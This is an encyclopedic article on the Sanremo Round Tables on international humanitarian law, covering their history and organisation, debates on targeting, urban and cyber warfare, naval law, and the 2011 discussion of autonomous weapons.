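# The Sanremo Round Tables on Current Issues of International Humanitarian Law

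## What the Round Table is, how it developed and what it publishes

The Sanremo Round Table on Current Issues of International Humanitarian Law is a conference on the law of war, held in September in Sanremo, on the Italian Riviera. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (the Institute), a non-profit training and research body based in the town, hosts the conference. The Institute traditionally organises it with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps develop this law. Over two or three days, government officials, military officers, scholars and humanitarian workers debate a single theme, and the Institute then publishes the talks as a book, the Proceedings. The conference makes no binding rules. The 49th edition took place on 9–11 September 2026.

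International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight wars and protects people who do not fight or no longer fight. Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977, adds rules on international armed conflict to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Many of these rules govern the conduct of hostilities, meaning whom and what a party may attack, and how. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack, under Article 57, are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as choosing a different weapon or hour. Article 36 requires a state to check, long before any battle, whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

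Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, explained how international humanitarian law applies to new technology in a 2011 speech published in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). The law has developed through both general principles and specific treaties. The principles cover every weapon, including those nobody foresaw when states agreed on them, while the treaties ban or limit particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Kellenberger found both approaches in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up explosive projectiles under 400 grams and declared that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. On this view, the general rules cover a new weapon from the start. Whether they are clear enough to apply to it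 remains an open question, and much of the Round Table's work has addressed it.

### The Institute and the ICRC

*Global Violence* (Odello and Beruto, 2011), the Proceedings of the 2010 meeting, includes a speech on the Institute's origins by Maurizio Moreno, then its president. A small group of jurists from thirteen countries founded the Institute in 1970, during the Cold War and shortly before the diplomatic conference that produced the Additional Protocols. Teaching became a large part of its work, and by 2010 some 12,000 people had taken its courses. The municipality lends the Institute its headquarters, Villa Ormond. Moreno also recalled the phrase "spirit of Sanremo", which Alexandre Hay, an earlier ICRC president, had coined about thirty years before to mean discreet and direct talk about hard problems, even between adversaries.

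Kellenberger said in 2010 that the ICRC had supported the Institute's courses with money, ideas and staff for four decades, and he called it the traditional co-organiser of the Round Table. In 2011 an ICRC vice-president joined the Institute's governing council. The partnership gives the meeting standing with governments and lets one of the most influential interpreters of IHL help set its agenda.

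### From the ninth meeting to the 49th

The Round Table had a wider scope in its early years. *Round Table at San Remo*, a short report in the ICRC's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, describes the ninth edition, which was also a "Red Cross Symposium". Hay led the ICRC's delegation, and the guests included refugee lawyers and representatives of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The participants split into two study groups, one on law and one on Red Cross policy. The legal group, chaired by the Dutch professor Frits Kalshoven, compared Additional Protocol I with customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. The policy group, under Ahmed Abu Gura of the Jordanian Red Crescent, discussed the Red Cross and human rights, Red Cross aid to refugees, and a paper from the UN refugee agency on current problems of protection.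 The Institute now has a separate department and courses for refugee and migration law, and the Round Table deals only with armed conflict.

The ninth meeting took place from 7 to 10 September, probably in 1983 but possibly in 1982. The report on it gives no year. One of the papers responded to a resolution of the Red Cross conference held in Manila in November 1981, so the meeting cannot have taken place before 1982. The *Review*'s October 1983 issue has an item with the same title as the report, *Round Table at San Remo (1983)*, which makes 1983 more likely.

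Neither 1982 nor 1983, the two possible dates for the ninth meeting, fits an unbroken annual count. The 34th edition met in 2011, and counting back one edition a year puts the ninth in 1986 and the first in 1978. The numbering therefore fell three or four years behind the calendar between the early 1980s and 2011. It is still unclear whether the Institute skipped some years or held meetings that it did not number. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's web page for the 2026 meeting, *49th Sanremo Round Table on Current Issues of IHL*, the conference has run annually since the Institute's foundation. That can't be true of the numbered series, since yearly meetings from 1970 would have made the 2026 edition the 57th. Italy's president, Mattarella (2024), was closer when he spoke of almost half a century in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella,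 alla 47ª tavola rotonda*.

From 2010 on, the edition number rises by one each year, including during the pandemic. The table below lists the themes of nine of these editions. For 2017 and 2023, it gives the subject instead of the official title.

| Year | Edition | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33rd | Global Violence: Consequences and Responses |
| 2011 | 34th | International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies |
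| 2017 | 40th | The Additional Protocols of 1977 and new conflicts |
| 2019 | 42nd | Whither the Human in Armed Conflict? IHL Implications of New Technology in Warfare |
| 2022 | 45th | After the Conflict, Before the Peace: Legal, Military and Humanitarian Issues During the Transition |
| 2023 | 46th | Putting IHL into practice, and access to humanitarian relief |
| 2024 | 47th | From the Battle of Solferino of 1859 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 |
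| 2025 | 48th | From Peace to War and Back: Putting IHL at the Center |
| 2026 | 49th | The New Character of Warfare and IHL (working title) |

Some themes were chosen to mark anniversaries. The 2010 meeting marked the Institute's fortieth year. Difesa Online's news item *The Application School at the round table on Humanitarian Law* reports that ten young Italian army officers who attended the 40th edition studied the Additional Protocols, then forty years old. The Institute's *42nd Round Table on Current Issues of International Humanitarian Law* (2019) linked a programme on new technology to the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. Other themes return because the problems recur. The Institute's *45th Round Table on Current Issues of International Humanitarian Law* (2022) dealt with the transition from war to peace, and the 2025 meeting returned to that subject.

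It is unclear whether the ICRC co-organised the 2026 edition. The Institute's *47th Sanremo Round Table on Current Issues of IHL* (2024) and *48th Sanremo Round Table on Current Issues of IHL* (2025) both describe the meeting as "traditionally organised in cooperation with" the ICRC, but the announcement of May 2026 does not mention the ICRC. In the local press, Sanremonews' *A Sanremo la Round Table dell’Istituto Internazionale di Diritto Umanitario* (2026) listed the mayor, Alessandro Mager, and the Institute's president, the retired general Giorgio Battisti, as opening the meeting. The ICRC's absence from the announcement is weak evidence that a partnership of several decades had ended, because the Institute posted the announcement before it had an agenda.

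### One edition from start to finish: 2011

The 2011 meeting, on new weapon technologies, illustrates how the Round Tables are organised. The Institute agreed the theme with the ICRC, and five coordinators then prepared the meeting. They were Erwin Dahinden, a Swiss brigadier general; Baldwin De Vidts, a former legal adviser to NATO's secretary-general; Cordula Droege, an ICRC lawyer; and two law professors, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg and Michel Veuthey.

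The meeting had many funders. Moreno told the audience that it could not have happened in such a poor economic climate without its supporters, and named Italy, Switzerland, Norway, NATO and the ICRC, along with the municipality, the Liguria region, a research institute in Rome, the local chamber of commerce and three national societies. One of the three, the Qatar Red Crescent, provided the Arabic interpretation. Several funders also sent participants. The Swiss state, for example, sent an opening speaker, a moderator and the brigadier general, who both coordinated the meeting and spoke on a panel. The line-up was therefore not necessarily a neutral sample of the world's views, though nothing suggests that a funder dictated what anyone said.

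The Institute's programme, *XXXIV Round Table on Current Issues of International Humanitarian Law* (2011), sets out a three-day meeting. On the first morning, the ICRC's president and Swiss, Italian and American officials spoke in the opera theatre of the town's casino. Five sessions followed in a hotel, on the technologies in general, improvements to older weapons, robots and remote-controlled systems, cyber warfare, and the way ahead. The session on robots had six speakers in three hours. The evening receptions and navy band concert, which were by invitation only, presumably also contributed to the "spirit of Sanremo".

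Moreno announced that the discussions would follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or the affiliation of anyone present. The rule is meant to let serving officers and diplomats think aloud without committing their governments.

Twenty-four people were due to speak on the panels, not counting moderators and those who opened or closed the meeting. Eleven worked at universities or research institutes, and most of these were lawyers, roboticists or arms-control specialists. Five came from UN bodies, NATO or a cyber-defence centre in Tallinn. Three were military officers and three were civilian state officials. The other two were a speaker from the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Vice-Admiral Yedidia Yaari, head of the Israeli arms company Rafael.

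Six of the twenty-four speakers worked in Switzerland, where the UN has many of its offices, five in the United States, three in Germany, and two each in Britain and Belgium. Canada, Egypt, Estonia, France, Israel and Russia had one each. None worked in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa or any part of Asia outside Israel. Moreno could fairly describe the audience as coming from several continents, but the speakers worked mostly in Europe and North America, while most of that decade's wars were fought elsewhere.

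Moreno complained that manufacturers were absent, and the panel list confirms this. He said that scientists, lawyers and commanders were arguing with one another, while industry "does not seem too keen" to join the public debate or to share its knowledge and business interests. Their absence matters at a meeting about new weapons because manufacturers know what a system can do, and a lawyer judging whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians depends on that knowledge.

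FrancoAngeli, an Italian publisher, released the book the following year. Heintschel von Heinegg, who had coordinated the meeting and given one of its two closing speeches, edited it. It contains the opening speeches, texts by nineteen of the twenty-four panel speakers, and the closing remarks. The five speakers without a text in the book include the one from Human Rights Watch and the Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli, whose subject was how IHL applies to robots and autonomous weapons. A footnote elsewhere in the volume names Sassòli among the experts present in Sanremo, so absence probably doesn't explain the missing text. At least one contribution changed before publication. The programme lists the roboticist Noel Sharkey as speaking on what robots and artificial intelligence can do, but his chapter in the book is about the spread of drones and the protection of civilians.

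The larger gap in the Proceedings is the lack of a record of the discussion. The contents list includes no transcript of the questions and replies, and under the Chatham House Rule a transcript could hardly identify the speakers. The Proceedings are therefore good evidence of the positions that speakers chose to put in writing, but they offer little evidence of how an audience of officers and government lawyers received those positions, or whether anyone changed their mind.

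### A route to influence

In an opening speech at the 2011 Round Table, Peter Maurer, then the Swiss secretary of state for foreign affairs and from 2012 the ICRC's president, praised the organisers for their "convening power". The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states sit alongside the Red Cross movement, was due to meet two months later, in November, and the ICRC was preparing a report for it on the challenges facing IHL. Maurer hoped that the Round Table would debate some unresolved questions and that the ICRC would include them in its report. His example was how to reconcile automated weapons and drones with distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

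On this route, experts in Sanremo identify where the law is unclear, the ICRC writes up what they find, and governments receive the result in a forum where they can respond. The people needed for this were certainly in place. Droege, the ICRC lawyer, helped coordinate the meeting and moderated its last session, and Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director of international law, was one of the two closing speakers.

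That same closeness makes it hard to establish whether the meeting influenced the ICRC. Kellenberger had already set out the ICRC's concerns about cyber operations, remote-controlled weapons and robots before the first panel began. If those subjects also appeared in the report, that would show little more than that the ICRC was consistent. Proof of influence would have to be a point that someone raised in Sanremo and the ICRC then adopted. Such a point would most likely have come up in the discussion, which left no public record. Maurer's account is best read as a description of the influence the meeting was meant to have.

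Arguments also spread less formally, through the people who take part. Maurer pointed out that six experts who had worked on a manual of air and missile warfare, adopted in Bern in 2009, were in Sanremo that week. Such manuals are not law either, but Maurer said that this one had affected the planning of air operations and the training of air officers on several continents. When the same small group takes part in both the Round Table and the drafting of a manual, its members can carry an argument from one to the other without any record of where it started.

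### Online meetings and the first Call to Action

After the pandemic the Round Table became a hybrid event. The 2022 edition was broadcast live online, and for 2024 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2024) set aside about thirty minutes of each session for questions from the room and from people watching remotely. Broadcasting the sessions gives officers who might speak freely in a closed conference room a reason to be more careful.

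The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2025) reported over 200 delegates from 45 countries for 2025. The Institute's *Newsletter N. 104* (2025) gives 200 participants, of whom 142 came to Villa Ormond, and its annual report gives 197. The online option has not made the meeting bigger than it used to be. The 2010 anniversary edition drew more than 300 people, although that figure includes guests at a ceremony. Language seems to have made more difference to who takes part. In 2025 the Institute brought back interpretation between English and Arabic for the first time since the pandemic, and credited it with a significant rise in participation from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Iraq, Jordan and Libya. For 2026 it offered interpretation between English, French and Arabic in every combination.

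The Proceedings have become easier to obtain. The 2011 volume cost 25 euros in print. *From the Battle of Solferino of 1859 to the Geneva Conventions*, edited by Pedrazzi (2025), covers the 2024 meeting and is free to download under a Creative Commons licence. Publication still takes up to a year. The Institute did not announce the volume on the 2023 meeting until September 2024, a week before the next Round Table opened.

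The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Sanremo Call to Action for IHL* (2025) was the first document of its kind from a Round Table. The Institute posted it on 17 November, two months after that year's meeting. Its seven pages summarise each of the seven panels in a paragraph, then list 34 recommendations, four to six for each panel. These range from teaching methods to the treatment of victims after a war. One calls for experience-based training rather than lectures alone, another for clarity on the legal status of unmanned vessels, and another for planning to start in peacetime for the return of prisoners and the clearance of explosives.

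The Institute's introductory note, *The Sanremo Call to Action for International Humanitarian Law*, calls the Call to Action a "shared commitment to act". It is unclear whose commitment this is, because the document has no signatories and does not record a vote or any other procedure by which the participants adopted it. It is neither a treaty nor customary law, so it does not itself bind states. A government that ignored all 34 points would break the law only where a point repeats a duty the state already has under a treaty or custom.

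Its weight therefore depends on whether officials find it useful, and the drafting does not always help them. Many of the recommendations are not assigned to anyone, and none has a deadline or a way to check progress. For instance, the call for a "global recognition mechanism" for good teaching of IHL does not specify who would run it. The panel summaries do not identify speakers, so readers can't tell whether a recommendation had the support of the whole room or began as one panellist's suggestion. The Proceedings appear later and are much longer, but they attribute each argument to a named person.

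## How attacks must be conducted: targeting, cities, cyber operations and the sea

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and some of the most active military powers, including the United States and Israel, never have. Customary law binds every state, so a pilot from a state outside the Protocol has to follow the Protocol's rules only where they are also custom. Frits Kalshoven's study group examined how far the two overlap at the ninth Round Table, in the early 1980s. According to *Round Table at San Remo*, the group concluded that the Protocol's rules protecting civilians from hostilities mostly codify custom and add little that is wholly new.

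On that view, the ban on attacking civilians binds even states that stay out of the treaty. But the group also held that the Protocol expands the custom it codifies, and left room for different opinions on the scope of particular rules. A government outside the treaty can therefore accept the core of a rule and still dispute the details.

Gabriella Venturini, an Italian professor of international law, wrote in *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015), the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's proceedings of the 2014 meeting, that lawyers generally accept the first Additional Protocol's articles on precautions as custom in wars between states. The law for civil wars is less settled. The second Additional Protocol, which covers them, has no rules on precautions in attack, and an ICRC study of customary law describes some of these rules as only "arguably" applicable. Marco Sassòli complained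 that lawyers increasingly derive custom for civil wars from lofty statements and from treaties written for wars between states, and ignore the practice of armed groups, which make up at least one side in every civil war.

### What counts as a target

The 2014 meeting, the 37th, took place on 4–6 September, just after a summer of fighting in Gaza. Fausto Pocar, then the Institute's president and a judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said one reason for the theme was that international criminal courts had concentrated on the rules that protect people and had said less about how to carry out attacks. As in 2011, the book does not include every speaker. The programme, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities* (2014), lists both Sassòli and the Israeli professor Yoram Dinstein on armed groups. Dinstein spoke, but only Sassòli's paper was published.

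Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, applied both tests to a house where enemy commanders regularly meet. The house contributes to military action but may well fail the second test, because the commanders could meet next door. If it has a fortified bunker or a tunnel entrance that its neighbours lack, destroying it brings an advantage. Lubell added that an attacker need not then wait for a meeting to begin. Commentators who think otherwise have borrowed a time limit from the rule on civilians who take part in fighting.

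Lubell's harder case was an apartment block with an enemy command post on one floor. Many lawyers treat the whole block as a single military objective. On this view, the residents still count as civilians, but damage to the other flats may not count as civilian damage. Lubell had the impression that many armies call the whole block a target but still count the damage to the other floors. He thought this was wise policy but confused legal reasoning, which matters because an army can abandon a policy whenever it likes.

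A larger disagreement concerns the enemy's economy. The US Navy's handbook treats objects that sustain the enemy's war effort as targets, including ships that export oil if the revenue helps to prolong the war. The ICRC reads Article 52 more narrowly, and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg described the split as one between the United States and the rest of the world. The narrow reading fits the text better. Oil revenue contributes to military action only after a government collects it and buys arms with it. If so indirect a contribution were enough, a country's main export industry would become a target whatever it produced.

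### Capture or kill

The protection of enemy fighters was also in dispute. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, described an enemy fighter hiding at the bottom of a well with a handgun, no food and no rope. The soldiers above are in no hurry, but they drop three grenades on him. Goodman argued that the law already forbids this. Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", which in his view includes a defenceless person who is not wounded and has not surrendered. Article 35 bans methods that cause superfluous injury, and a group made up mostly of government experts had stated in 1973 that a soldier who can be captured should not be injured or killed.

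Darren Stewart, a British army colonel and lawyer, saw no state practice to support such a rule. British doctrine lists the benefits of taking prisoners, such as intelligence and lower enemy morale, but contains no duty to capture first. He added that commanders could not enforce such a duty because they cannot watch every soldier.

Stewart and Goodman disagreed less than they seemed to. Stewart conceded that the grenades would be hard to defend, and Goodman accepted lethal force as a first resort unless it was manifestly unnecessary. Stewart's practical objection also has little force against Goodman's second case, in which senior officials have weeks to plan, conclude that capture would be militarily easier, and choose to kill for diplomatic reasons. Goodman's evidence is weak, however. He admitted that the Protocol has no explicit rule of this kind for combatants, and statements by experts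 before a treaty cannot substitute for what states later agreed or did. Françoise Hampson, a human rights lawyer at Essex, proposed as a compromise that there be "no obligation to detain unless" circumstances make detention feasible. She warned that if specialists in IHL could not agree on their own rule, human rights courts would apply theirs.

### How much care is feasible

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on an army's resources. Pnina Sharvit Baruch, a retired Israeli colonel and lawyer, described how Israeli forces in Gaza telephoned residents before attacking their building and sometimes fired small munitions at the roof as a further warning. She did not think the law required this, and colleagues in other militaries had asked her to stress that because they did not intend to do the same. She accepted, however, that some general warnings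 are too vague to be "effective", as Article 57 requires. Warnings can also come too early. NATO bombed Belgrade's television station eleven days after the Yugoslav authorities received a warning, and by then the staff had gone back to work.

If every careful practice became law, armies would have a reason to be less careful. But the duty already depends on what is feasible with the means available, and an army with the phone numbers, the surveillance and the time would struggle to argue that leaflets were the best warning it could give. Poorer forces have fewer choices. Omari Begoidze, a Georgian colonel, admitted that his army had no high-precision munitions and that this raised the risk to civilians. Sassòli pointed out that an armed group may have only one weapon that can reach its enemy.

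Christopher Penny, a Canadian professor of international affairs, criticised the idea that a campaign should expect no civilian casualties, calling it "a dangerous political fantasy". A spared target may go on to kill civilians, so the standard can move the deaths elsewhere and relieve the intervening government of blame. That argument depends on predicting what the spared target will do, which may be no more reliable than estimating the harm an attack would cause. Penny's remedy is easier to accept. He wanted governments to provide better weapons and more surveillance, and sometimes to accept more risk to their own forces, so that commanders can take more precautions.

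### One attack, step by step

Juan Carlos Gómez Ramírez, a colonel and legal adviser in the Colombian Air Force, described a case from his own work at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's 2014 meeting. He was driving home in heavy traffic when a general telephoned from a command centre to ask whether to let the pilot of an AC-47, a plane armed with machine guns, fire on guerrillas in Cauca. The pilot could see them. They were wearing civilian clothes and launching gas cylinders, used as crude and inaccurate rockets, from among houses. They were in front of a house with a white flag.

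The first test is distinction, under which the guerrillas were legitimate targets while they were launching rockets, whatever they wore. The neighbours were not, and neither was the house unless the guerrillas were also using it. The weapon was a harder problem, because Gómez knew that the plane's guns were "saturation weapons", which need many shots to hit the centre of a target. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker cannot, in the circumstances, direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Firing those guns among houses might therefore have been unlawful even if the expected military advantage outweighed the expected civilian harm.

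The next step is to assess proportionality. Stopping the rockets was a military advantage, but Gómez asked whether troops could take the ground afterwards. They could not, because the guerrillas had mined the area, and the general expected to wait until the next day. The guerrillas could remove their launchers in the meantime, which made the likely gain smaller. That gain had to be weighed against the danger to the people in the houses, whose number Gómez did not give. The guerrillas' choice of position did not reduce those people's protection because, as the German law professor Robin Geiss explained in another session, one side's use of human shields does not change the attacker's obligations. There is no formula for weighing these facts, and Gian Marco Chiarini, an Italian general who had commanded troops in Iraq in 2004, said that no manual could relieve a commander of such choices.

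Precautions would have required the general to look for a less harmful weapon or a better moment, and to call off the attack if the expected harm was excessive. Gómez mentioned no better weapon. He advised the general to bring the plane home and, if the pilot had been filming, to show the recording at a press conference, which the general did.

The advice is legally sound at all three steps, but Gómez said he gave it mainly because he feared that the launchers would disappear, leaving the general with what looked like two dead civilians in front of a white flag. About 1,500 Colombian soldiers and police were then under criminal investigation, and courts had sentenced 600 members of the military to between 20 and 60 years in prison. Gómez did not say what the guerrillas later did with their rockets, and Penny wanted governments to take any such later harm into account.

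### Explosive weapons in cities

The AC-47 raised the question of how accurate a weapon must be before an army may use it in a town. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer who helped coordinate the 2014 meeting, showed that judges had struggled to answer it. In the Martić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the use of rockets with a dispersion of about a kilometre against Zagreb was indiscriminate. In the Gotovina case, the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military objective as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard without offering another. Gisel called this a missed opportunity and cited Judge Pocar's dissent.

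The critics of the 200-metre standard had a good point, since the law judges a commander by what he could foresee, not by where the shells landed. But a commander also needs to know how much expected error is too much, and the tribunal did not settle that.

The ICRC favoured avoiding explosive weapons with a wide impact area in densely populated places, even though no treaty expressly bans them there. Gisel included in this category large bombs and missiles, inaccurate weapons such as mortars and unguided bombs, and systems that fire many munitions at once. Begoidze, whose army relied on such artillery, agreed about multiple rocket launchers. Some governments shared the ICRC's view. Others said the existing law was enough and the problem was poor compliance.

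The 2020 Round Table returned to the subject in five webinars between 9 September and 7 October. The ICRC's *43rd Sanremo Round Table on "New Dimensions and Challenges of Urban Warfare"* (2020) summarises the discussions among lawyers, officers, humanitarian workers and people with an architectural view of the city. It puts more weight than Gisel had on effects away from the explosion. A city depends on connected services, so damage to one can disrupt the others and harm people far outside a weapon's impact zone. Gisel had already mentioned that when an explosion breaks a water main or a buried power line, hospitals stop working properly and disease spreads.

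In 2014 Lubell found no clear agreement on whether the law requires commanders to count this indirect harm when judging proportionality. The 2020 summary does not settle the question either. It names no speakers and presents their contributions as personal views, so it is useful for its description of the harm. The more officers learn from it about how urban services fail, the harder it becomes for them to call such a failure unforeseeable.

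### Cyber operations, 2011 to 2025

Computer networks present the same problem, because soldiers and civilians often share them. In his 2011 keynote, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, Jakob Kellenberger asked how an attacker could foresee the effects on civilians if the enemy's military used the same connection as a nearby hospital or water system. He was also concerned about anonymity, because if nobody knows who carried out an operation, it is hard to tell whether it is part of an armed conflict and therefore whether IHL applies.

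Herb Lin, chief scientist at the US National Research Council, explained that an intruder needs access to a computer, a vulnerability to exploit and a payload, meaning the instructions for what to do once inside. The payload may destroy or disrupt something, which Lin called an attack, or it may copy information, which he called exploitation and regarded as ordinary espionage. The victim cannot tell which it will do until it runs. Lin also said that 95 per cent of American military communications passed through civilian infrastructure, which indicates the scale of the problem that worried Kellenberger.

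Lin did not think that cyber operations were always worse for civilians. He imagined a generator that powers a defence ministry and, unknown to the attacker, a hospital. Bombing or hacking it would cut off the hospital, but the bomb would be more likely to kill people nearby. He was also less pessimistic than Kellenberger about attribution, which he considered practically impossible only when the attacker uses a new technique, leaves no clues, keeps the secret perfectly and has no known motive. Suleyman Anil, who ran NATO's cyber defence section, blamed the remaining difficulty mainly on poor cooperation between countries. These views are more reassuring for an investigator than for a commander who has to decide within hours how to respond.

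Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, did not think any of this was a legal crisis. He noted that states had long argued about harm done without explosions, from sieges to economic pressure, and about targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as Iraq's power grid in 1991. He expected no comprehensive treaty soon, barring a catastrophe. The law would instead develop through the claims and reactions of states. This would be slow because governments hide both the operations they carry out and those they suffer.

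Geiss feared that the existing definition of a military objective might turn most of cyberspace into a target, because almost any computer can serve a military purpose. He considered a narrower definition, immunity for systems such as central servers, and a rule allowing only reversible operations against mainly civilian systems, but he expected states to accept none of them. His fear was somewhat overstated, because destroying a computer brings no definite advantage if the enemy can switch to another as easily as the commanders in Lubell's house example can move next door. This argument gives much less protection to central servers and cables that the enemy cannot easily replace, which are the systems civilians depend on most.

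Geiss's other example was a bicycle. Its destruction in an attack legally counts as civilian damage, however small, but as he read the law, cutting off online banking for thousands of people without breaking anything does not. He wanted the law to recognise the ability to communicate as worth protecting in itself.

The word "attack" matters because the rules on proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. Suppose a military unit disables a city's payment system in wartime without damaging any equipment. If this is not an attack, those rules do not require the unit to weigh the harm to civilians, although it still has a more general duty to take care to spare them. If loss of function is enough to make it an attack, the unit must weigh the harm and look for a less damaging method. Even then, Geiss's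 bicycle problem arises again unless the loss of function also counts as damage in the weighing.

By 2025 opinion in Sanremo had moved towards the broader reading. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's Call to Action reports that one panel largely welcomed an interpretation of "attacks" that includes "certain forms of loss of functionality", because it protects civilians, but does not specify which forms. The panel also heard a warning that overly inclusive approaches to hybrid activities, meaning hostile acts by states short of open war, could extend IHL beyond its proper limits. IHL restrains violence, but it also permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. One danger is that a government that treats every serious hack as part of an armed conflict might claim that permission too. The warning is compatible with the broader reading, because a state can read "attack" broadly once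 a war exists and still be slow to conclude that one has begun.

### The sea

In 2014, Heintschel von Heinegg had urged similar restraint in treating naval incidents as armed conflicts. Ships fire warning shots and collide in disputed waters without anyone calling it war. If each incident counted as an armed conflict, the states involved could claim wartime rights to stop, search and capture merchant ships, including those of neutral countries.

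Those rights are also why the status of an uncrewed vessel matters. Since the Paris Declaration of 1856 outlawed privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to wage war, many states have reserved such rights for warships. Lawyers dispute whether an uncrewed craft is even a ship, let alone a warship. Heintschel von Heinegg contrasted a strict German view with a more liberal American one, and thought the formal test made little sense between enemies. The test is meant to let neutrals know who is entitled to stop them. This suggests that a navy could use uncrewed craft against enemy warships but would need a recognised warship to stop a neutral merchant vessel.

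There is even less law on seabed cables. Heintschel von Heinegg estimated that they carry nearly 98 per cent of international data traffic, but the only wartime treaty rule he could find, from 1907, covers cables between occupied and neutral territory. A group of experts completed the San Remo Manual, a text on the law of armed conflict at sea, under the Institute's auspices in 1994. It requires parties to "take care to avoid" damaging cables and pipelines, which he considered too weak. A cable that carries military data can become a military objective through its use, just as a shared computer network can. Cutting it is plainly an attack, since it causes physical damage. It is harder to decide how much of the disruption to civilians ashore the attacker must take into account.

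The 2025 panel on naval warfare took up the same subjects while experts were revising the Manual. It discussed the status of uncrewed vessels, the protection of civilian ships and crews, and regions where civilians depend on undersea infrastructure to survive. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law recommends clarifying the legal status of uncrewed vessels, including whether they may exercise wartime rights, and updating the rules on cables, pipelines and seabed sensors. It proposes no wording for either change. The Manual does not bind states, so a firmer rule on cables would have practical effect only if governments wrote it into their naval handbooks or came to accept it as custom.

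## The 2011 debate on robots and autonomous weapons

The targeting rules assume that a person judges each attack, as the Colombian general and his legal adviser did in the AC-47 case. At the 34th Round Table, in September 2011, speakers asked how those rules would apply when a machine picks the target. They disagreed about whether software could ever make such judgments, and whether armies should leave the decision to it even if it could.

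In his keynote, published in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's proceedings, Jakob Kellenberger distinguished three kinds of weapon. A remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, has a person at the controls, perhaps very far away. An automated weapon, once deployed, detects a particular type of target and fires by itself. His examples included some anti-vehicle mines and a sentry gun that holds its fire if an approaching person speaks the right password. An autonomous weapon would also learn or adapt to changing circumstances. Kellenberger said that nobody had yet turned such a system into a weapon, and that programming one to apply IHL might prove impossible.

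He had doubts about automated weapons too, because it was unclear how they would tell a wounded soldier from an able one or estimate civilian harm. But he conceded that a programmer could make a robot behave "far more cautiously on the battlefield than a human being". He added that the duty to take precautions might require a commander to consider using a robot or a drone if it would spare civilians.

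Other speakers used the word "autonomous" more loosely. Ronald Arkin, who directed a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought even a landmine was a robot in many respects, since it senses and acts. William Boothby, deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, had in mind an aircraft that compares what it detects with stored data and attacks if the match is good enough. Kellenberger would have called that aircraft automated. Some of the disagreement in the book is therefore smaller than it looks, because when Boothby argued that autonomous attack could be lawful, he meant attack by something much simpler than the learning machine that worried Kellenberger.

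### Arkin's standard: better than soldiers

Arkin expected armies to build these weapons because the pace of fighting left people less and less time to decide. The Phalanx gun on American warships already had a mode in which it shot down incoming targets without the captain's approval. As Arkin understood it, the operator of a Patriot air-defence missile had about ten seconds to stop it from firing. He called the "human in the loop" a red herring, since the phrase could mean a person who approves each shot or one who sends a machine to take a building with whatever force is necessary.

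Arkin thought a robot would be acceptable, even if imperfect, once it did better than human soldiers at sparing civilians and their property. He believed this was possible for several reasons. A robot has no right of self-defence, so it can hold its fire and risk destruction where a frightened soldier would shoot. It also need not feel anger or frustration, could combine information from more sources than a pilot can follow, and could report crimes by the soldiers around it. He admitted that such reporting might damage trust within a unit, and that soldiers might destroy a robot that reported them.

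Arkin's software had three main parts. The "ethical governor" is an add-on that permits or blocks lethal force. The "ethical adaptor" imitates guilt, and Arkin compared its effect to a general restricting a weapon whose effects his forces do not understand well. The "responsibility advisor" is meant to keep a human accountable for what the robot does. Arkin also wanted a robot to be able to refuse an order it judged unethical and to explain its decisions.

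Arkin had tested all this only in simulation and kept no lethal robots in his laboratory. One scenario was based on a real case in which a request to fire went up to the Pentagon, which refused it. Arkin thought that a drone with satellite navigation and a map of forbidden zones could have reached the same decision alone. It probably could have, but a case that a map can settle is easy for a computer, so it is little evidence of whether software could decide if a man at a window is a sniper.

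Arkin called the work a proof of concept. He wanted to introduce such robots gradually, alongside soldiers and only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He advised against using them autonomously in counter-insurgency, because they were still poor at telling fighters from the many civilians present.

He cited Haditha, the Iraqi town where US Marines killed civilians in November 2005, to show how badly people clear rooms. But the Marines there were fighting a counter-insurgency war, and his restriction would have kept robots out of that kind of war.

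### The survey of American troops

Arkin's main evidence against human soldiers was a US military survey from Iraq. He reported that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. He also said that 17 per cent of those surveyed thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

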